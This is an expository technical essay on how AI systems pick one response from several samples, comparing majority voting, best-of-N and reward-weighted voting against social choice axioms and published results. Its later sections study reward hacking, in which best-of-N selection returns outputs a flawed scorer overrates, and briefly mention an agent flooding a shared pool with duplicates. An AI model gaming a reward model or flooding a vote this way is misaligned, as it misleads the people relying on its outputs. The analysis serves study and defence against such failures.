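# Social choice axioms and the choice of a rule for combining candidate AI outputs

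## Candidate outputs, ways to combine them, and the axioms

A large language model generates text piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses. Many AI systems sample several complete responses, compare them, and return one. The rule that picks the response may be a single line of code, but two sensible rules can pick different responses from the same set. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn votes or ratings into one decision, has dealt with such rules since the eighteenth century. Its main tool is the axiom, a precise condition that a good rule ought to meet, such as that a candidate should never lose because one more person voted for it.

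Test-time scaling means spending more computation when a system answers. *Two Sample Sizes in Test-Time LLM Ensembling* (2026) describes sampling more than one response as a standard way to improve performance. In the basic procedure, set out in *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (2026), the system draws N independent samples from an unchanged model at a fixed temperature (the setting that controls how random the draws are), then chooses one. Choosing helps only if the samples vary enough. In that paper, the samples of open-ended text did not, and every selection rule performed at the level of a single sample.

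The choice is trivial for tasks with an exact checker. If a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a formal proof, accepts one of the outputs, the system can return that output. A complete test suite does the same for code. Most prompts come without an exact checker. A math word problem has a right answer, but the system doesn't have access to it, and a request for advice may have several good answers or none. The system can then use two imperfect signals, how many outputs agree and how highly a scorer rates each one. A scorer is anything that assigns a number to an output, such as a reward model (a network that predicts which responses people would prefer), a verifier that looks for mistakes, a second language model acting as judge, or the generating model's own confidence.

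How the system uses these signals can greatly affect its accuracy. Hua, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compare to Correct*, used a model with 1.7 billion parameters to sample 32 solutions to each problem on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition. Returning the most frequent answer gave 69.5% accuracy. Returning the solution with the best perplexity, a measure of how probable the text is under the model, gave 36.0%. A better confidence measure raised the second figure to 62.0%, so accuracy depended on the measure as well as the rule.

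### Three rules on one pool

Call each complete response a candidate output, and the N outputs for one prompt the pool. Output $i$ gives a final answer $a_i$ and has a score $s_i$. All outputs with the same final answer $a$ form an answer group, $G(a)$. Three basic rules need nothing more:

- Majority voting returns the answer with the largest group, the $a$ that maximises $|G(a)|$.
- Best-of-N returns the single output with the highest $s_i$. As a value for answers, this is $\max_{i \in G(a)} s_i$.
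- Reward-weighted voting returns the answer whose outputs have the highest total score, $\sum_{i \in G(a)} s_i$.

Majority voting is technically plurality voting, since the largest group need not contain more than half of the pool. It is also called self-consistency, and *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) describes it as the default way to combine step-by-step reasoning samples when no trained scorer is available. Some variants of reward-weighted voting apply an increasing function to the scores before adding them.

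Here is a pool of six outputs on which the three rules disagree.

| Answer | Scores of its outputs | Group size | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 | **3** | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.7, 0.6 | 2 | 0.7 | **1.3** |
| C | 0.9 | 1 | **0.9** | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns A, reward-weighted voting returns B and best-of-N returns C. A is the sensible choice if the scores are close to noise, and C is if the scorer is nearly perfect. All three rules can be described by raising each (positive) score to a power $t$ and then adding up the results for each answer, where $t$ sets how much weight differences in score get. At $t = 0$ each output counts as 1, so the sum is a vote count, as in majority voting. At $t = 1$ the sum is the total score, as in reward-weighted voting. As $t$ grows, the highest single score dominates the sum, which gives best-of-N as the limiting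 case.

### Voters, candidates and Arrow's theorem

In an election, a set of voters submit ballots on a set of candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the full collection of ballots a profile, and defines an aggregation rule as a function from profiles to outcomes. Two programs that always produce the same winner from the same ballots are therefore one and the same rule, however they work inside, and an axiom is a condition on that mapping from ballots to winners. A few axioms can pin a rule down completely. In 1952 Kenneth May proved that, for two candidates, majority rule is the only rule that handles every profile, treats all voters alike, treats both candidates alike, and lets any change of vote break a tie in the direction of the change. (Condorcet's jury theorem, on when a majority is more accurate than its members, is a separate and statistical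 argument for the same rule.)

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow set out five conditions for a rule that turns the rankings of two or more voters into a single collective ranking, and he proved that no rule meets all five when there are three or more candidates. The rule must accept any set of individual rankings. Its output must be complete and free of cycles. If every voter prefers x to y, so must the group. No single voter may dictate the result. The last condition, independence of irrelevant alternatives, is that the group's preference between x and y may depend only on how the voters rank x against y. For example, whether a committee ranks tea above coffee must not depend on where anyone ranks juice. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) draw the usual conclusion that anyone who wants to combine rankings without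 a dictator has to weaken independence of irrelevant alternatives.

Arrow's theorem constrains a system that picks among sampled outputs less than it first appears to. Arrow assumed that ballots carry only an order, with no way to compare one voter's strength of preference with another's. If the inputs are numbers on a common scale, the analogues of his conditions can all be satisfied together, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A single scorer does put its numbers on one nominal scale, though that scale may not be meaningful. Best-of-N avoids the theorem more crudely, by being a dictatorship in Arrow's sense, with the scorer as dictator. Dictatorship is also common in systems where several language-model agents work together. *An Electoral Approach to Diversify LLM-based Multi-Agent Collective Decision-Making* (Zhao, Wang and Peng, 2024) surveyed 52 such systems and found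 that most either gave one agent the final say or used plurality.

### The axioms for choosing an output

The first axiom is **independence of clones**. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) introduces it with a school election. At twelve, Tideman ran for class treasurer against a girl named Michelle and also nominated her best friend, Charlotte. Tideman received 13 votes, Michelle 12 and Charlotte 11. If Charlotte's supporters all had Michelle as their second choice, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without the extra nomination. Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between two of them or level with any of them. The group must have at least two members and leave out at least one candidate. A rule satisfies the axiom if removing one clone never changes whether a given outsider wins or whether the winner comes from the clone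 group. Plurality fails because clones split their votes. The Borda count, which gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on each ballot, fails for the opposite reason, since a candidate gains from having a slightly inferior clone on the ballot.

Conitzer and colleagues point out that chatbot responses may often be very similar, which makes this axiom more important for AI than for choosing restaurants or treasurers. But exact copies of a long response are unlikely, so *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), a paper on training reward models, calls the exact axiom a very weak guarantee. It considers approximate clones instead, such as a response with one adjective swapped for a synonym.

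**Scale invariance** requires the winner to stay the same when the scores are rescaled. It has three versions, which correspond to different views in welfare economics about what information a measured number contains. The weakest covers multiplying all scores by the same positive number, as in a change from inches to centimetres. If the scores in the table are multiplied by ten, B still wins under reward-weighted voting, with 13 against 9 and 8. The shift version covers adding a constant to all scores or subtracting one. Adding 1 to every score changes the totals to 3.8 for A, 3.3 for B and 1.9 for C, so reward-weighted voting now returns A. This version matters in practice because a reward model that learns only from comparisons between pairs of outputs learns differences between scores, and its zero point is arbitrary. The ordinal version, the strongest, covers any change that preserves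 the order of the scores. Cubing the original scores preserves the order of the six outputs, but C now wins with 0.729 against 0.559 for B and 0.062 for A.

The word monotonicity covers three separate conditions. Under **score monotonicity**, raising the score of an output that backs the winner cannot make the winner lose. Tideman calls the version for ranked ballots non-negative responsiveness, which requires that moving a winner up on one ballot, with everything else in place, does not make it lose. A cautious variant of best-of-N that throws out any score above 0.95 as a probable error violates score monotonicity. If C wins with a score of 0.9, raising that score to 0.97 makes C lose.

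Under **support monotonicity**, adding an output that backs the winner cannot make the winner lose. The published counterpart is positive involvement. *The incompatibility of the Condorcet winner and loser criteria with positive involvement* (Holliday, 2026) defines it by adding a voter who ranks the winner alone in first place. A rule that returns the answer with the highest average score violates support monotonicity. In the table, C leads with an average of 0.9. Adding an output for C with a score of 0.3 lowers its average to 0.6, and B wins with 0.65.

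**Scaling monotonicity** is a different kind of condition because it refers to the truth. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines it formally for a fixed prompt, and so for a fixed probability that the model produces the right answer. Let $\epsilon$ bound the scorer's root-mean-square error over the model's own outputs, and let the loss be the expected gap in true quality between the best possible output and the one the rule returns. The rule is scaling-monotonic if for every tolerance $\delta > 0$ there are an error level $\epsilon_0$ and a number of samples $N_0$ such that the loss stays below $\delta$ whenever $\epsilon \le \epsilon_0$ and $N \ge N_0$. Majority voting fails this condition. If a model gives one particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right answer 40% of the time, the wrong answer is almost certain to win with enough samples, even if a perfect scorer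 is available. Di and colleagues prove that best-of-N also fails. Despite its name, the condition allows the loss to rise and fall as $N$ grows, as long as it eventually stays below $\delta$.

A designer cannot demand every axiom on such a list. Holliday proves that no method based on ranked ballots can satisfy independence of clones, satisfy positive involvement, always elect a Condorcet winner (a candidate who beats every other head to head) when one exists, and let a single extra voter settle any tie in favour of any of the tied candidates. Allowing a larger fixed number of extra voters does not remove the conflict. The theorem does not apply to the three basic rules, which do not take ranked ballots, but it matters for any attempt to replace them with a more sophisticated election.

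### When a ballot is also a candidate

This vocabulary assumes that voters and candidates are distinct. In Tideman's class, 36 pupils voted and three stood for office, and Charlotte's nomination added a candidate without adding a voter. Holliday sorts axioms by this distinction, with independence of clones covering candidates who join or leave and positive involvement covering voters who join. When a system samples one more output, it adds both a voter and a candidate, because the output counts as a vote for its answer and is also a text the system could return.

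Adding three copies of C's only output to the pool in the table makes majority voting return C, by four to three. If the copies are clones, this violates independence of clones, because A is outside the clone group and has lost to it. If they are three further votes, majority voting has worked as intended. The pool alone does not determine which description is right. More generally, if exact copies count as clones, any rule that satisfies support monotonicity must either never change its winner when an output is repeated or violate independence of clones. Suppose adding an exact copy of some output changes the winning answer. The copied output cannot have backed the original winner, because extra support never hurts a winner. The copy has therefore made an answer outside its own clone group lose, which independence of clones forbids.

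Michelle and Charlotte hurt each other because each ballot named only one of them, but outputs with the same final answer can help each other because the system pools them before counting. If the system fails to recognise that outputs agree, they split the vote again. For example, three paraphrases of the same advice get one vote each and lose to two identically worded outputs. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* guards against this by grouping outputs by meaning instead of exact wording and returning a representative of the largest group.

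An older technique from machine translation, minimum Bayes risk decoding, keeps the two roles apart on paper. It takes a list $H$ of candidate texts and a list $R$ of reference texts, and returns the candidate with the highest average similarity to the references:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\max_{h \in H} \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{r \in R} u(h, r)$$

Each reference works as a ballot, and $u$ measures how much support that ballot gives each candidate. *It's MBR All the Way Down* (2023) shows that self-consistency is the special case in which $u$ is 1 if two outputs give the same final answer and 0 otherwise. A duplicate added only to the candidates $H$ has the same average as its original and leaves every other average unchanged, so, ties aside, it cannot affect whether a different output wins. A duplicate added only to the references $R$ is an extra vote. *Efficient Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding using Low-Rank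 Matrix Completion Algorithms* (2024) notes that in practice the two lists are usually the same set of samples, and *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) explains that sharing one set saves computation. A designer with enough compute for a second batch of samples can keep ballots and candidates separate.

Even then, a repeated output might not be an honest additional vote. Conitzer and colleagues discuss false-name-proofness, the requirement that nobody should gain by taking part several times under different accounts. Twenty outputs that all repeat the same reasoning error look more like one voter with twenty accounts than like twenty voters. Whether duplicates count as evidence depends on how they were produced, and the axioms do not settle that.

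A smaller difficulty is that clones are defined by full rankings, which sampled outputs don't provide. Hua and colleagues observe that a sampled output gives only its first choice and a confidence score, leaving the order of all other answers unknown. Tideman similarly notes that the ballots in plurality elections generally do not show who is a clone of whom. A single scorer does rank the whole pool, but any two neighbours in a single ranking count as clones, even if one output is a proof and the other a recipe. For outputs, the definition of a clone must therefore require similar text or meaning as well as closeness in the ranking.

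### Three threats

Scores are miscalibrated when they do not match the true probability or degree of correctness, as when a scorer gives 0.9 to outputs that are right 60% of the time. If the better output in every pair still has the higher score, a rule with ordinal invariance returns the same result as it would on corrected scores. A rule that adds up raw scores may not, as the cubing example showed. If the scorer puts outputs in the wrong order, for example because it overrates long ones, no form of scale invariance helps.

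Near-duplicate flooding fills the pool with many versions of one output. It can happen by accident, when a model keeps falling into the same line of reasoning, or on purpose, when one of several agents contributing to a pool submits the same thing repeatedly. The relevant axiom is independence of clones, and false-name-proofness is the corresponding axiom for voters. In its exact form, independence of clones does not cover near-duplicates. Best-of-N is immune to perfect copies with identical scores, since they cannot raise the maximum. But if the scorer is noisy, twenty paraphrases will get slightly different scores, which gives the same content twenty chances to get a high score by luck.

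Reward hacking is selection that raises the measured score while true quality falls or stalls. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the case in which quality falls. The definition applies to a selection method with a setting that controls how hard it selects, such as N in best-of-N. As the setting increases, the average measured score rises and the selected outputs drift further from what the model would ordinarily produce. Hacking occurs if, at every setting above some threshold, average true quality is lower than at the threshold while the measured score keeps rising. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Similarly, the highest-scoring output tends to be one that the scorer has overrated,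 and this tendency strengthens as the number of outputs grows.

No axiom on the list rules this out directly, because the input to a rule is only a set of answers and scores. Suppose two pools have identical answers and identical scores, but the output that scores 0.9 is excellent in the first and worthless in the second. Every deterministic rule must return the same winner from both. Independence of clones, scale invariance, score monotonicity and support monotonicity only restrict how the winner may vary with the answers and scores, so a rule can satisfy all of them and still return the worthless output. Best-of-N, the rule that the winner's curse describes, satisfies all of them, at least for perfect copies. Score monotonicity even rules out one defence, which is to distrust an output because its score is suspiciously high.

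Scaling monotonicity comes closest, because it is the only one of these conditions that refers to true quality. It excludes best-of-N because a scorer with a small average error can still badly overrate a few rare outputs, and a large enough pool will contain one of them. This problem is similar to the winner's curse. But the guarantee holds only if the scorer's average error is small. If the scorer is wrong about a large share of what the model writes, a scaling-monotonic rule may fail as badly as any other.

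## Majority voting over sampled answers

A system using majority voting extracts the final answer from each output and returns the most common one, without using any scores. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced the method for language models in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, calling it self-consistency. They prompted each model to write out its reasoning and finish with "The answer is" followed by its answer, so that a simple parser could extract it. With majority voting over 40 samples per question, Google's PaLM-540B solved 74.4% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, compared with 56.5% when it gave a single response by always choosing the most probable next piece of text.

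Wang and colleagues reasoned that a hard problem can often be solved in several ways that all reach its one right answer, whereas mistaken attempts tend to reach different answers. If so, votes concentrate on the right answer. Majority voting fails mainly on questions where many samples share the same wrong answer. It can also fail at the extraction step, if the parser splits the vote by treating 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers.

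### The jury theorem and the modal ceiling

The usual justification for majority voting is the jury theorem that Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose a group must choose between two options, one of them correct, and each voter independently picks the correct one with the same probability, above one half. The probability that the majority is correct then increases with the (odd) number of voters and approaches 1. If each voter is right 60% of the time, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) also describes an extension by List and Goodin to more than two options. There, a voter's probability of picking the correct option can be one half or less, as long as it is higher than the probability of picking each wrong option.

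Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that jurors are independent and competent. If each sample is treated as a juror, the first premise holds when the prompt and sampling settings are fixed, because the samples are then independent draws from one distribution. The second can fail, because on some questions a model gives one particular wrong answer more often than the right one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a general tension between these two premises. Jurors who all heard the same convincing liar may judge independently of each other, given what they heard, but each of them is probably wrong. Averaged over all trials, the jurors may be competent, but then their errors are correlated, because misleading evidence in a trial affects all of them. Under more realistic premises, a very large majority is only as reliable as the evidence its members share.

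As the number of samples N grows, the most frequent answer almost surely becomes the model's most probable answer, its mode. The accuracy of majority voting on a benchmark therefore approaches the share of questions whose mode is right, a limit that *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) calls the modal ceiling. Extra samples cannot raise this limit. On a question where the mode is wrong but the right answer has some chance of appearing, accuracy falls to zero as N grows, even though the pool becomes nearly certain to contain the right answer.

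### How fast the vote settles

Let $p_1$ be the probability that one sample gives the right answer, and $p_k$ the probability that it gives wrong answer $k$. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, prove that if the right answer is more probable than every wrong one,

$$\Pr(\text{vote is right}) \ \ge\ 1 - \sum_{k \ge 2} e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2},$$

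and that if some wrong answer $k$ is more probable than the right one,

$$\Pr(\text{vote is right}) \ \le\ e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}.$$

The first result follows from a standard Chernoff bound argument. Each sample changes the right answer's lead over answer $k$ by $+1$, $-1$ or 0. For any $t > 0$, the probability that the lead is zero or negative after $N$ samples is at most $(p_1e^{-t} + p_ke^{t} + 1 - p_1 - p_k)^N$. The expression in parentheses is smallest when $e^t = \sqrt{p_1/p_k}$, where it equals $1 - (\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2$, which is at most $e^{-(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$. Summing these bounds over all the wrong answers gives the first result. The second result follows in the same way with the two answers exchanged.

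Majority voting can succeed on one question and fail on another with the same single-sample accuracy, depending on how the errors are spread. For example, suppose a single sample is right 40% of the time on each of two questions. On the first, three wrong answers each have a probability of 20%. The exponent is $0.0343N$ for each wrong answer, so the vote is right with probability at least 90% after 100 samples and 99.7% after 200. On the second, a single wrong answer has a probability of 60%. The exponent is $0.0202N$, so the vote is right with probability at most 13% after 100 samples and 1.8% after 200.

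The square roots also show why majority voting needs so many samples to separate two answers with similar probabilities. If the two leading answers have probabilities of 35% and 33%, the bound on the chance that the second overtakes the first does not fall below 5% until about 10,000 samples. At ordinary pool sizes, the two answers are almost equally likely to win.

### What the ceiling costs

Bay and Yearick measured the modal ceiling on published samples from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, using 256 samples for each of the 500 competition problems in the MATH-500 benchmark. A single sample was right about 27% of the time. Majority voting reached 45% by about 64 samples and hardly improved afterwards, while the share of problems with at least one right answer in the pool rose to 88%. The right answer had a probability above one half on only 20% of the problems, so more than half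 of the vote's successes came from problems that the model usually got wrong. The right answer could win on those problems because the errors were scattered among different wrong answers, as Wang and colleagues had hoped. On GSM8K, with a larger Llama model and up to 10,000 samples per problem, majority voting levelled off at 87%, although the right answer eventually appeared for every problem.

The gap between the two curves overstates what a better rule could recover. Among hundreds or thousands of samples, some right answers are lucky guesses or come from faulty reasoning, and a careful checker would have no good grounds to pick them. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) reports a smaller loss, with the right answer sampled at least once but outvoted on 6.6% of all problems.

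Yu, Tan and colleagues (2025) give an example of a wrong mode in *Extending Test-Time Scaling*. On Problem 3 of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 2, which is wrong, more often than 4, the correct answer. As they raised the number of votes to 30, accuracy on that problem fell steadily, while accuracy on Problems 1 and 5 rose and then levelled off. They ran only five trials per problem, so the curves are rough, but their direction matches the theorem's prediction.

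Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, drew 64 samples for each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science. Compared with a single sample, voting lowered the expected accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 65.7% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points. Voting moves accuracy on a question towards 100% if the right answer is the most common one and towards 0% if it isn't, so if the right answer leads on only about a third of the questions, accuracy must fall on most of the others. These rates are weak evidence about stronger models, because both models are small and Llama's accuracy was barely above the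 25% expected from random guessing.

Bahuguna also tried to predict which questions voting would harm. The system drew eight samples, accepted their leading answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise voted over all 64 samples. This saved samples but left accuracy within 0.2 percentage points of ordinary voting. Where agreement was highest, Qwen's leading answer was right only 52.5% of the time, and Llama's was right 28.6% of the time.

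Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested whether reasoning at length before answering makes voting safer, using two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing their weights. Althoubi drew eight samples per problem on five benchmarks and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. Reasoning raised this rate in all ten comparisons, for example from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500 with the 8-billion-parameter model. But it also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 37% to 14% on average. The two effects roughly cancelled, and on MATH-500 voting closed about a quarter of the gap between single-sample accuracy and a perfect score, with or without reasoning.

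### Effective votes

A common way to express shared error is an effective number of votes. The formula comes from survey statistics, where several people from one household tell a pollster less than the same number of strangers would. If every pair of votes has a correlation of $\rho$ in whether they are correct, then the share of correct votes among N has the same variance as it would among

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

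independent votes. At $\rho = 0.3$, eight samples count as about 2.6, and no number of samples counts as more than $1/\rho$, or 3.3. Bay and Yearick call this limit the correlation ceiling.

The value of $\rho$ depends on whether the samples come from many questions or from one. When Bay and Yearick pooled samples from a whole benchmark, they found correlations between 0.4 and 0.6, because samples for an easy question tend to be right together and samples for a hard one wrong together. At those values, 10,000 samples per question give about as much information about a model's average accuracy on the benchmark as two independent samples would, which matters when choosing between more samples and more questions to measure accuracy. For repeated draws on one question, they compared five separate runs and estimated $\rho$ at about 0.0007, so eight samples are effectively eight independent votes.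 The majority can still be wrong if the distribution they come from favours the wrong answer.

Confusing the two correlations leads to bad predictions. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of two kinds of yes-or-no question, and a model is right 90% of the time on the first kind and 30% on the second, so a single sample is right 60% of the time. The correlation across questions is 0.375, which gives nine samples an effective number of 2.25. Two or three independent votes at 60% would give an accuracy between 60% and 65%. But a majority vote over nine samples is right 99.9% of the time on the first kind of question and 9.9% on the second, for an average of 55%, which is worse than a single sample.

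Votes on one question become dependent when the voters can see each other's answers. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) had teams of up to 30 copies of a language model debate their answers. On hard multiple-choice questions, 30 debating agents produced no more variety of answers than one. Of the changes they tested, only building a team from different models overcame this limit. Varied answers can still have dependent errors. On open-ended mathematics, agents can give many different answers and all be wrong together.

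### Varied prompts in a mathematics competition

If repeated samples favour the same wrong answer, an obvious remedy is to vary the prompt. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried this in AIMO 3, the third AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize, which set 50 olympiad-level problems with a five-hour limit on a single GPU. The open model gpt-oss-120b made eight attempts at each problem. Over 21 runs with one standard prompt, it scored between 34 and 42, with a mean of 39.3.

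Nitarach then changed the prompt for some attempts, instructing the model to begin with small cases, work backwards, or classify the problem first. Replacing either three or five of the eight standard prompts gave a score of 40, and an even split between the four prompts gave 38. When all eight attempts used the same alternative, the scores were 37, 39 and 36. A prompt instructing the model to start by writing code scored 41, but two repeats scored 38 and 34. Changing the model had a much larger effect. With the same number of attempts, the smaller related model gpt-oss-20b averaged 31.0.

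Nitarach concludes that more diversity makes performance worse. But each mix was run only once, and identical runs of the standard prompt had a standard deviation of 1.7, so the scores show only that no mix clearly helped. The system also gave confident attempts more weight and stopped once four attempts agreed, so it did not use plain majority voting.

Nitarach's explanation is that sampling at a high temperature already removes the correlation between errors, and the evidence offered is a set of 19 correlation estimates, all negative. These estimates carry no information. If $v$ of the N attempts at a problem are right and $\hat p = v/N$, the estimator is

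$$\hat\rho = \frac{\frac{v(v-1)}{N(N-1)} - \hat p^2}{\hat p(1-\hat p)} = -\frac{1}{N-1},$$

whatever the value of $v$. Eight attempts always give −0.14 and three always give −0.5.

The modal ceiling suggests a better explanation. When a pool mixes several prompts, the vote converges on the answer with the highest average probability across them. Varied prompts therefore help on a question only if they lower the average probability of a leading wrong answer enough for the right answer to overtake it. Weaker prompts may just as easily lower the probability of a leading right answer. Bay and Yearick predict that more varied answers would raise the ceiling, but they do not test this, and the competition scores do not support it.

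The competition's hosts found that 20 attempts by gpt-oss-120b include a right answer on about 45.5 of the 50 problems. Nitarach attributes the gap between that figure and the best score of 42 to right answers that lost the vote. Part of the gap probably exists because the voting runs had eight attempts instead of 20.

### Majority voting and the axioms

Majority voting doesn't use scores, so changing them cannot change the winner. It therefore satisfies all three versions of scale invariance, as well as score monotonicity. A miscalibrated scorer cannot affect the answer, and neither can an output that exploits a reward model. Reward hacking can still affect the answer before the vote, if training against a flawed reward model has made a wrong answer the generator's most common one. It can also affect the text the user sees, because the system must still choose one output from the group that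 gave the winning answer. Yu and colleagues left that choice to the model, so a preference for persuasive but faulty solutions could influence it.

Majority voting loses little accuracy by ignoring scores that come from the generator's own confidence. Althoubi compared it with seven confidence-weighted methods on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, no weighted method was significantly better in any of the 280 combinations. The weighted votes picked the same answer as the plain vote on 98.5% of the problems and were right 56.3% of the time on the rest. Wang and colleagues had found a similar result on GSM8K, where weighting each PaLM output by its length-adjusted probability gave 74.1% accuracy, against 74.4% for plain counting. Majority voting would also ignore scores from a separately trained reward model, which may contain information that the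 generator's confidence lacks.

Majority voting satisfies support monotonicity because an extra output for the winning answer adds one to its count and leaves every other count unchanged. Since every output adds to a count, the rule is also open to flooding, in which enough extra copies of an answer make it win.

Majority voting fails scaling monotonicity. The second bound of Nguyen and colleagues shows that whenever a question's most probable answer is wrong, the probability that majority voting returns a wrong answer approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples are added.

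### When majority voting is the best possible rule

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proves that majority voting is Bayes-optimal when N voters choose among K options and all voters have the same accuracy $x$. Bayes-optimal means that no other rule based on the same votes can be more accurate. The proof assumes that the votes are independent once the correct option is fixed. It also assumes that the system shuffles the option labels at random and that voters respond to the content of the options and not their order, so each voter's errors are spread evenly over the wrong labels.

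The reason is short. If option $s$ has $v_s$ votes, the probability of the observed votes, supposing that $s$ is correct, is

$$x^{v_s}\left(\frac{1-x}{K-1}\right)^{N-v_s},$$

which is proportional to $\left(\frac{(K-1)x}{1-x}\right)^{v_s}$. With four options and an accuracy of 40%, the fraction equals 2, so each vote doubles the odds of the option it supports. The option with the most votes is the best choice as long as the fraction is greater than 1, which requires an accuracy above $1/K$. Voters who did worse than random guessing would make the option with the fewest votes the best choice.

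Ai and colleagues apply the result to repeated samples from one model. These samples have equal accuracy, but they are not independent given only the correct option, because they share whatever makes the question misleading. Shuffling the labels doesn't remove this dependence, since the samples can all still select the same wrong answer under its new label. If two wrong answers on a four-option test were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong labels, they would coincide one third of the time. Althoubi found that the two Qwen3 models' wrong answers on GPQA Diamond coincided between 61% and 77% of the time.

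A weaker condition is enough to make majority voting the best rule if the system has only the vote counts. With the labels shuffled, the counts distinguish the options only by rank, so the system can only choose which rank to pick. Majority voting is then best if, for every pattern of counts, the first-place option is correct at least as often as any other. Strong models probably meet this condition on most questions. It is doubtful that Llama-3-8B meets it on GPQA Diamond, where its leading answer was correct only 28.6% of the time even at the highest agreement.

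## Best-of-N and reward hacking

Best-of-N returns the output with the highest score, however few other outputs agree with it. It can therefore return a right answer that appears only once in the pool, which majority voting would discard. But best-of-N relies completely on the scorer being accurate about the few outputs it rates highest.

### Why the highest score is an overestimate

Suppose a pool contains $k$ equally good outputs, and the scorer adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each score. Best-of-N then picks the output with the largest error. On average, the winner is overrated by $1.54\sigma$ when $k$ is 10, $2.51\sigma$ when $k$ is 100, and $3.85\sigma$ when $k$ is 10,000. For large $k$ the average approaches $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln k}$, which grows slowly but without limit.

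If the outputs also differ in quality, part of the winner's high score is deserved. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the split for the case where quality $X$ and error $Z$ are independent and normal. An output whose score is $e$ above average has an expected quality above average of

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}\; e.$$

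If quality and error have the same spread, half of the winner's lead in score comes from higher quality. The score still overstates the winner's quality, but the winner's expected quality keeps rising with N. This kind of noise wastes samples without making the result worse, so it cannot by itself explain reward hacking.

Quality falls only if the highest scores go disproportionately to bad outputs, and a small flaw in the scorer is enough to cause this. Suppose one output in 1,000 is worthless but gets the maximum score of 1, while every other output gets a score equal to its quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-N returns a worthless output whenever the pool contains one, so its expected quality is $0.999^N \cdot \frac{N}{N+1}$.

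| Number of samples | 1 | 10 | 31 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the pool contains a worthless output | 0.1% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| Expected quality of the output returned | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

A test of this scorer on 100 random outputs would probably find no error at all.

The flaw can also be less extreme. Suppose the scores of right outputs are normally distributed with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of wrong outputs are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Right outputs score higher on average, but 2.3% of each kind score above 3, and 0.38% of wrong outputs score above 4, compared with 0.13% of right ones. If the model produces both kinds equally often, the winner of a large enough pool is probably wrong. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*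 (2026) uses extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima, to characterise when best-of-N improves steadily and when it suffers reward hacking.

### Overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues studied overoptimization by measuring how quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the gold model, as the ground truth. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of responses ranked by the gold model. They then selected outputs with a proxy and scored them with the gold model.

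They expressed the strength of selection as a distance $d$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the selected outputs and the model's ordinary ones. For best-of-N the divergence is $\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}$, which makes $d$ about 1.2 for 10 samples, 1.9 for 100, 2.4 for 1,000 and 3.2 for 60,000. The average gold score, measured from the level of a single sample, followed the curve

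$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d).$$

The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the result well when they then tested up to 60,000. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

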